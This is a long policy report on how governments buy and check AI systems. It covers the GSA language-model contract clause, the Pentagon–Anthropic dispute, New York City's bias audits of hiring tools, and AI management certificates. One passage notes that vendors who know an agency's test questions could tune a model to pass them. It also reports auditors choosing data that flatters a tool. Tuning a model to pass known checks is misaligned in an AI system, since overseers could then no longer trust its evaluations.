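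Sanchez-Graells found that the annexes on accuracy and security in the European Union's model clauses are largely blank. This is understandable because nobody can write one accuracy standard for both a parking camera and a welfare system, but it leaves the hardest part to the buyer. A useful annex for the imaginary housing office's tool might require that approval rates for two groups differ by no more than 5 percentage points, that the office test this twice a year on 1,570 applications from each group, and that the vendor fix any breach within 60 days. The office needs someone who understands both statistics and housing policy to write such an annex.

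There are many general principles for AI. *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanchez-Graells, cites a United Nations report that counted more than 1,000 AI-related standards worldwide but still found significant gaps in how states protect human rights when they buy and use AI. The knowledge needed to turn principles into requirements is divided between vendors and buyers. *Fairness Theatre* argues that vendors know a system's data and what it optimises for, while public institutions know the people it will affect, and that procurement contracts keep each from informing the other's decisions. A contract could instead require the vendor to explain its choices before the buyer accepts them.

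### Whether any of this changed a purchase

Governments have clearly adopted these practices. More than 600 public bodies have joined the GovAI Coalition, and three of the seven cities in the interview study had already changed how they buy AI. But adoption may not change which products governments buy, since a city can attach the FactSheet to every tender and still choose the same ones.

The interviews by Johnson and colleagues include a few cases in which a check changed a decision. One city's council had passed a policy requiring an AI review. When a vendor told the city's chief data officer that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she rejected the product because that answer was unacceptable under the policy. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker.

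Stories of uncooperative vendors were much more common, and many of those purchases went ahead. In some cities, the people who reviewed AI had no power to stop a purchase. In others, the vendor had added AI to software the city couldn't do without, and staff struggled to turn the AI off. Rebecca could refuse because her council had given her the authority. Other cities could give their reviewers the same authority more easily than they could hire a team of AI experts, since a reviewer doesn't need to understand R-squared to reject a vendor that won't report any results.

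There is even less evidence of prevented harm. In the closest case, a vendor of autonomous drones openly told a city where the technology was inaccurate, and the city wrote its rules to keep staff from using the drones in those places. The rules probably prevented some mistakes, but nobody can say how many. It is also unclear whether Rebecca's refusal prevented any harm, because the product might have worked well.

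Researchers could get better evidence by following one product across many cities. Vendors often sell the same system to dozens of governments, only some of which review it carefully. If the careful cities had fewer wrongful refusals, false alerts or complaints per thousand uses, that would suggest their reviews helped, although careful cities may also run their systems better in other ways. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the GovAI Coalition help governments share their experiences as customers, which would be a start. But cities would first have to record the errors, and many employees in the interview study thought monitoring was the vendor's job.

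## The US federal contract clause for language models

The US federal government can write one set of AI contract terms for many agencies, whereas cities largely negotiate with vendors on their own. The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of this work, negotiating long-term contracts from which other agencies can order. In September 2026 GSA issued a standard clause for contracts that involve large language models, section 552.239-7001 of its Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), which took effect on 19 October. Under the clause, agencies may test a model while their staff are using it, and contractors must report changes that make the model worse.

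### How GSA brought in the clause

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an authorised departure from a published regulation for a whole category of contracts. This lets an agency change its purchasing terms first and hold the formal rulemaking afterwards. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memo by GSA's senior procurement executive, explains the arrangement. GSA added the clause to the memo, known as RGO-2026-01, on 28 September.

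Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, must use the new text in tenders from the effective date and may use it sooner. They may also add it to an existing contract if the contractor gets something in return. The clause lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a permanent regulation, after another round of public comment. The memo's main purpose is to carry out a presidential order to shorten purchasing rules, but it also adds a long list of new duties.

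The clause applies when an agency buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) or another product in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It applies only if government data also goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause doesn't cover a consultancy that uses a chatbot only for its own internal work. It also doesn't cover a prediction program like the sepsis model, because that isn't a language model. GSA's first draft would have covered AI in general.

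### What an agency can check

The most useful provision for assurance gives the government the right to test the system. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), an article on the news site FedScoop, reports that the government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, adds that the agency can test the system as its own users have it, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for doing so. A vendor therefore can't satisfy the clause by demonstrating a separate copy that might behave differently.

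The testing right still gives only black-box access, because it doesn't cover the model's weights or activations. The customer does the testing, so this is a second-party check, not an independent audit. Part of the clause stems from a July 2025 executive order that told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, so the limit probably reflects government policy as well as vendors' wishes.

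An agency that gets a bad result can stop using the model "at any time" without proving that the contractor broke a promise. This matters because the promise about accuracy is hard to break. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritises accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. Compliance depends on the contractor's conduct rather than the model's error rate, so a contractor that worked hard could comply even if its model got one answer in ten wrong. To show a breach, the agency would need to know how the contractor built and configured the product, but its tests show only what the product does.

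The contractor must also tell the agency about a material change that makes the model less accurate or capable, weakens its safeguards, or makes its output more biased. The deadline is seven calendar days, and Zava points out that it runs from when the contractor identifies the change. The notice therefore comes after the change, and a contractor that never tests for such changes may never have to send one. A notice should be informative, because it must describe the change, the reason for it, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the evaluation found.

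A contractor that materially violates the clause has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer. This self-reporting works only if the contractor knows about the violation and is willing to admit it. The contractor has some reason to be candid, because a company that knowingly conceals a breach while billing the government risks a fraud suit.

For AI agents, the contractor must also supply a summary of the steps an agent took, the sources it retrieved, which model handled each request and whether human reviewers had access, to the extent the system records them. The routing records could help an agency check whether it is getting the model it is paying for, although the contractor being checked supplies them. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

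The clause has a flow-down requirement because other companies hold some of the relevant information. The main contractor must pass the terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model and handle government data. It must also make best efforts to vet these companies, and use documents such as their signed statements to show that it has complied. The agency then has records and a company to hold responsible, but it can't tell from these whether the statements are true.

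Under the last provision, if the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor owes the costs of decommissioning the system, up to 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the cap is $500,000, so if decommissioning cost $800,000, the agency would pay the remaining $300,000. The 2025 executive order had called for vendors to bear these costs and set no cap.

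### When the upstream developer replaces the model

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a tool that summarises appeal letters for its staff. The vendor pays a separate developer for access to the tool's language model. The developer then announces that it will retire that model.

Zava gives real dates for a model retirement. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic notified customers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. In a hypothetical case, the agency's tool uses the older model and its contract already contains the clause.

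Because the developer decided to switch models, the vendor is under a weaker rule than if it had made the decision itself. It must tell the agency within five business days, by 7 October, and make best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it's available. If the vendor had made the decision, it would have had to use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If the vendor takes all five days and the new model is already available, the agency has 54 days to test it. If the developer had given only two weeks' notice, the agency might have had one week. Many vendors build on other companies' models, so this exception could turn out to be the usual case.

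The agency could then run old appeal letters through both models. Suppose it has 500 letters, and staff judge that the old model summarised 450 correctly and the new one 435. The new model did worse on 40 letters and better on 25. The drop is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could just about be chance. Staff would have to mark 1,000 summaries in about eight weeks to get even this uncertain result.

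The vendor's seven-day notice might fill some of the gaps. The vendor can test the new model itself, but only the developer knows what it changed and why. In this example, the developer runs the model on its own servers, so it handles government data and falls under the flow-down rule. If the vendor had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on the vendor's servers, the developer would not have handled the data and would owe the agency nothing. But nobody could then have retired the model without the vendor's agreement.

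If the agency decides that the new model isn't good enough, it can suspend the tool, but the old model disappears on 30 November, so staff would have to go back to reading every letter. The agency may also struggle to terminate the contract for cause, because a vendor that passed on the news in time and did its best to provide the replacement has arguably done what the clause requires. Federal agencies can generally end a contract for their own convenience, but they normally have to pay for the work already done, and the rule on decommissioning costs covers only terminations for cause.

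The agency is still better off than a buyer without the clause, which might learn about the new model only when its summaries started to look different. A private company could negotiate for more than the clause provides. Zava suggests asking for the developer's retirement notice to compare with the vendor's migration dates, and trying the testing route during the pilot. This is good advice for agencies too, since a right to test is of little use if nobody has prepared the test cases.

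### The objections and what GSA changed

GSA released its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and allowed two weeks for comment. It had planned to include the clause in the next update of its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies order. After companies asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of that update (Wiley, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026).

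The first draft would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. GSA dropped that provision in a second draft, published on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, capped decommissioning costs and required the government to give a contractor written notice and time to fix a problem before terminating for cause.

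The proposed clause drew more than 75 comments. The most persuasive objection from contractors was that it would make them answer for things they don't control. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft's duties reached developers, operators and integrators that might have no contract with the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a company that assembles a product can't guarantee or disclose what the model's developer controls. That is true, but an agency has even less influence over the developer, and if the company that chose the model won't take responsibility for it, probably nobody will.

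Open-weight models made the problem worse because anyone can download one, so a contractor may have no dealings with the people who made it. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called it unworkable to pass duties on to developers of these models. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked to exempt developers that don't host anything. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

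GSA largely accepted this principle. The table shows the main changes that Will reported.

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which subcontractors the duties reach | Depends on their role, such as developer or integrator | Depends on whether they handle government data |
| How carefully the contractor must vet them | Due diligence | Best efforts |
| How long the government may suspend a model | Until the contractor has dealt with performance problems | At any time, with no stated limit |
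| Political content | No "partisan or ideological judgments" built into the model | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |

The second and third changes make the clause tougher on contractors, so GSA didn't simply give in to industry.

The final clause also separates fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, from open-weight models. Contractors don't have to pass on the rules about foreign ownership and control for fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can inspect a fully open model much more thoroughly. However, a developer that only publishes weights and never handles government data doesn't seem to meet the clause's definition of a subcontractor, so it's unclear to whom contractors would pass on the rules.

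Contractors also disliked secret tests. The June draft allowed assessments without warning and against undisclosed benchmarks, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). BSA, which represents software companies, wanted the government to use widely available methods. Vendors need to know how an agency reached a bad result to dispute it or fix the problem. But if they know the questions in advance, they can tune the model to answer those and little else. An agency could address both concerns by publishing its method and a few sample questions and keeping the other questions private.

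The procurement scholar Tillipman, who described regulation by contract as inadequate in the military case, worried about what an agency's use of a model reveals. If an antitrust office suddenly asks a chatbot hundreds of questions about one industry, the vendor could guess that an investigation is coming, even though no single question is secret. At a listening session in July, Tillipman proposed a test for protecting such patterns, and the final clause contains a very similar one.

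Not everyone was satisfied. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, welcomed "many improvements" but thought several provisions could still keep companies out of the government market (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

### Enforcement so far

There is no public evidence yet that an agency has tested a model, suspended one or received a notice under the clause. That isn't surprising after less than two months. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule only on 6 November, so many of the contracts it is meant for have had it for a few weeks at most.

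Debarment, which shuts a company out of federal contracts, is a stronger sanction than a share of the decommissioning costs. Under the rules in Koses' memo, GSA may consider it when poor performance continues over time or affects more than one contract. The company has 30 days to respond, can ask for the evidence and can argue its case in person. If it raises a genuine dispute about important facts, an official may hold a hearing. A large vendor would fear debarment much more than losing a quarter of one order, but GSA is unlikely to start such an involved procedure because a chatbot has become slightly less accurate.

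Agencies may also lack the staff to use the clause. Someone has to write and run test cases, decide whether a change is "material" and argue with vendors that disagree. The Pentagon's purchasing workforce, at least, has been shrinking. The July version of Koses' memo advises GSA purchasing staff with questions about the new rules to ask the agency's AI assistant first and email the policy office if they still need help. It also encourages the public to use AI tools to compare the old and new rules, since GSA doesn't expect to publish a marked-up version. AI tools may be adequate for finding a paragraph in the rules, but they would be a poor substitute for someone who can tell whether a three-point drop in accuracy is real.

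### Testing for ideology

Agencies can use the clause to check safety, but they can also use it for other purposes. The 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, explained how to apply the principles in its December 2025 memo M-26-04. OMB told agencies to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model cards (short descriptions of a model and its tests), and to give users a way to report bad answers.

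An earlier OMB memo, M-25-22 of April 2025, applies to AI purchases in general. It covers data ownership, bars vendors from training on non-public government data without consent, and is meant to keep agencies from depending on one supplier. Both memos are instructions to agencies. The GSA clause puts some of the same aims into a contract, which binds the vendor, and adds the right to test.

The final clause dropped most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles", although contractors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. Tillipman greeted the cut with "Hallelujah" and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But the government kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause apparently leaves officials to interpret. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants models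 tested for bias but feared that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version still left some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts did.

The accuracy standard has a similar weakness. The government can use it to demand reliable answers, but an official could also use it to reject an unwelcome answer as unobjective. Because the government can suspend a model at any time, the vendor might have to comply without finding out whether the official was right.

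### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department had used its buying power against a vendor's restrictions before GSA published its first draft. Its negotiations with Anthropic on the terms for military use of Claude stalled over mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The department reportedly wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic did not agree by the deadline set by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February.

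Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. President Trump told every federal agency to immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth still expected Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months while the department moved to another supplier.

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, both of which deal with the danger that someone could sabotage a product or spy through it. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, as it explained in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026). On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and the wider ban on Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the other, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some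 irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the rulings together shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it keep working with other agencies. Defense contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

In a final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin also noted the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with the company after calling it a risk. A week later, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, insisted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms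 Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Lin's case had left the second designation to the D.C. Circuit, which had sided with the Pentagon by the end of September. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes that decision to a broad reading of the supply chain statute.

The government has defended the designation as lawful and necessary for national security. A serious argument for its position is that elected officials and the law determine what the military may do, and a company's usage policy has no comparable authority. A commander also can't depend on a tool that might refuse a lawful order during an operation.

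Anthropic argues that the government illegally retaliated against it. There is also a safety argument for its position, because a developer may know better than any customer where its model is unreliable, and limiting use is one of the few protections the developer can still apply after a sale. The Pentagon could also have bought from another company. It is normal for a buyer to refuse a product because of its terms, but Hegseth's announcement went much further and would have cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military.

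The dispute is a reason not to assume that a powerful buyer will use its power to make AI safer. The Pentagon had more leverage than any city or hospital, and it used that leverage to remove restrictions. GSA's first draft seemed to take the same approach. The law firm Burr & Forman connected the draft with the Anthropic dispute in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, because the draft would have stopped vendors' safeguards from blocking lawful tasks. GSA dropped the "any lawful" licence after a public comment period, whereas the Pentagon had acted by ultimatum. This is some evidence for Mulligan and Bamberger's view that slower public procedures are worth having.

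The D.C. Circuit's decision could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360. That would weaken assurance, because the GSA clause relies heavily on contractors to report their own problems, and a company that has seen a competitor blacklisted may keep quiet.

Other parts of the government have continued to buy from Anthropic. On 28 October MeriTalk reported that GSA had expanded its deal for Claude, with a 40 per cent discount on usage for federal agencies.

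## New York City's required bias audits of hiring tools

New York City requires some private buyers to have their systems tested, whereas the GSA clause gives federal agencies a right to test that they don't have to use. Under the city's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, and must publish a summary. The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that no government had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

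### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces it, defined "substantially assist" narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion supported by people or other evidence.

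If two companies license the same program for scoring CVs, one that gives the score more weight than anything else needs an audit, while one that gives the score and the interview equal weight doesn't. Any bias in the program is present in both companies' scores. Each company also decides for itself whether the law covers it, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. Those familiar with its drafting said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. In public comments, civil society groups often asked the city to delete the "substantially assist" test, while industry asked the city to keep it. The city kept the test. But the final rules widened the definition of covered tools by removing part of the description of machine learning, according to National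 Law Review's *NYC DCWP Adopts Rules to Implement Law Governing Automated Employment Decision Tools*.

The employer has to arrange the audit, although it usually licenses the tool from a vendor. The department's guidance states that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". Groves and colleagues explain that the city has authority over employers in New York but not over software companies based elsewhere, and that employment law mostly concerns whoever makes hiring and firing decisions. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and how to request an alternative. The employer doesn't have to grant the request unless another law, such as one protecting disabled people, requires it.

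### What the auditor calculates

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which the auditor works out for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. This falls short of the four-fifths guideline, under which US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that the guideline is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination.

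Small samples make the ratio imprecise. With 200 applicants of each sex, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.47 to 0.95, so the tool's true ratio might meet the guideline. With 2,000 of each, the interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.74.

Many tools give candidates a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the law requires only that the auditor compare the share of each group that scored above the median, even though employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

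Local Law 144 sets no consequence for a low ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 can keep using the tool unchanged. The law's supporters expected that publishing the ratios would lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to demand better ones. Illinois took a more direct approach and has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

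Applicants could still use a published ratio of 0.67 as evidence against a New York employer in a discrimination case under other laws. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer with a bad result may find it cheaper to hide the audit than to publish it. The risk of federal action may have fallen since then, though private lawsuits over hiring software continue. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

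### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The employers were mainly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about employers such as warehouses or restaurants. After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

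A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or may have paid for an audit but didn't publish the result. Outsiders can't tell which of these is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York.

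Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below the 0.8 guideline, but this may be because employers with worse results chose not to publish them. Auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the guideline, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the study began, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

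### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

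In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 40/250, or 16 per cent, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50 women instead, the rate would be 90/250 and the ratio 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group, and the figure drops to 28 per cent if they have the same demographic mix as the other applicants.

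Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which is defensible because a ratio based on five applicants means very little. But this exclusion removed 20 per cent of the ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

An auditor can get a larger sample by pooling data from several employers that use the same tool, but pooling can hide a bad result at one of them. Suppose ten employers each screen 100 men and 100 women and advance 30 of the men. Nine also advance 30 women, but the tenth advances only 15. The pooled ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.95, while the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5. Employers are supposed to add their own data to the pool, but Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of it came from the company that had posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer,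 Citizens and Burlington on tools made by HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be legal, since the rules allow pooling, but someone applying to JetBlue learns little about how JetBlue uses the tool.

Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and 16 per cent of the reports were based on test data. In one audit, the applicants' scores were generated with a random number function. The results of such an audit have no clear connection to how the tool affects real people.

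### How auditors got their data

The law doesn't specify what access an auditor should have. As Cen and Alur observe, it also leaves auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a list of applicants' groups and results, without seeing the model.

Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said even that list was hard to get. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor often holds the data and may not want to release it. Some auditors faced non-disclosure agreements between their client and the vendor. One had to take "a very hard stance" with a vendor to get the data. Auditors often settled for an API or database that gave them limited access to the relevant records.

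Some clients shared little until the first results indicated a problem, and then gave full access. Others didn't record race or sex and thought this meant their hiring couldn't be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Auditors often guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One auditor admitted that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

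The rules on independence are also loose. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but needs no licence, and the employer chooses and pays for the audit. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and considered it independent, although this is an internal check, not a third-party audit. Several audit firms also sold advice on responsible AI, while US law bars financial auditors from selling some kinds of advice to the companies they audit. One auditor argued for working closely with clients because they needed better data practices before anyone could audit them well. Clients may need that help, but a different firm could provide it. Employers would still choose and pay their auditors, which is a problem because an experiment with pollution auditors in India found that they reported more truthfully when the companies they audited didn't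 choose and pay them.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the system "ineffective". The state Comptroller's office is separate from the city Comptroller's, which audited the MyCity chatbot.

The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. State auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department received only two complaints in two years. The low number isn't reassuring,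 because rejected applicants seldom know whether software scored them or whether the law covers that software.

The state auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies, drawn from lists compiled by the Cornell and ACLU researchers. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review didn't cover employers that hadn't. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, the agency behind MyCity.

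The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But it had hardly looked for violations, so finding few is weak evidence of compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, get technical advice and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 possible violations the state had found, so nobody has established how many of them were real.

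WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Mamdani expanded the department's budget and staff, and that it now has a research and analytics division. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and worker protection, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. However, law firms and audit companies have a commercial interest in predicting a crackdown, and it isn't yet clear that the department will re-check bias audits. The City Council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, but the study won't change which tools need an audit or what happens after a bad result.

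### Which faults a different law could fix

Local Law 144 has done some good. One auditor said it got clients thinking about responsible AI and gave them a single document describing their system. Another called it "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but makes later ones better. The table shows how a later law could improve each feature of this one, based on suggestions from the three studies and a few obvious additions.

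| Feature | A better rule | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it | Finding employers that don't declare their tools |
| Auditor independence | License auditors and ban them from advising the companies they audit | The employer still chooses and pays the auditor |
| Pooled data | Require each employer's own results, at the cut-off it uses | Small employers have too few applicants for a precise ratio |
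| Publication | Make employers file the audit in a public city register before they use the tool | A bad result can still help someone sue the employer |
| Complaints | Have the city choose employers to inspect | The city needs staff who can judge an audit |

The coverage test, the missing register and the reliance on complaints are faults of this law, and the city could fix all three without changing who orders the audit. It could also require employers to act when an impact ratio is low, although a strict cut-off at 0.8 would penalize some employers for results that were due to chance.

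Other problems are likely to arise whenever a law makes the user of a system order the audit. The user may not hold the data, can't repair the model and has a reason to choose a lenient auditor. If 200 employers license the same tool, they may pay for 200 audits that repeat much the same work. Putting the duty on the developer, as proposals for frontier AI do, would avoid this duplication and make the data easier to access. But the developer would also have a reason to choose a lenient auditor, and may not know where each employer sets its cut-off or whom it interviews.

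Vendors and employers would do better to divide the work of auditing hiring tools. The vendor could have the tool audited once and give each employer the records of that employer's applicants, and the employer could publish the selection rates at its own cut-off. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted vendors to publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. New York City may not be able to require that of vendors based elsewhere, but employers can make access to their applicants' records a condition of buying the tool.

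## Certificates, and what happens when the vendor pays the auditor

A vendor that has its hiring tool audited once for all its customers also chooses and pays the auditor. Certificates already work this way. A company pays an outside body to examine it and shows the result to prospective customers. A city that can't get error rates from a vendor may accept a certificate instead, so it needs to know what the outside body examined and whether that body could be strict without losing business.

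### What a certificate covers

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO designed it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products. According to *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, a page from the UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, the standard covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement.

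Suppose the company selling the housing office its rent-assistance tool has a 42001 certificate. Its staff have listed unfair refusals as a risk, decided to compare approval rates once a year, and kept minutes of the meeting where managers discussed the results. An auditor could find all of this in order and certify the company even if the tool approves 50 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of another, because the standard sets no maximum gap. The standard also sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define what would be safe for a tool that decides who gets help with rent, so the company largely chooses its own measures and targets.

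The certificate still has some value. A certified vendor should at least have records of its own tests, which the office can ask to see, while a vendor with no process may have nothing to hand over. The office should also check the scope, because a company can seek a certificate for only one division or product. Certificates normally last three years, with a lighter check each year, and the vendor may replace the model several times between checks.

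ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the competence of certifiers. It adds to an older standard for bodies that certify any management system. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. IEC (2025) classes the certification as a third-party activity, although the company seeking the certificate pays for it.

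BSI, a British standards and certification company, announced in November 2025 that it was the first body with UKAS accreditation to certify companies against 42001. According to UKAS, accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. In the housing office's case, UKAS would have examined BSI, and BSI would have examined the vendor's management, but neither would necessarily have tested the tool on any applications. BSI also sells a separate service that tests algorithms, models and datasets, and a report from that service would be much closer to what the office needs.

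Many software vendors also offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, the accountant might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check whether the vendor cut off their access on time.

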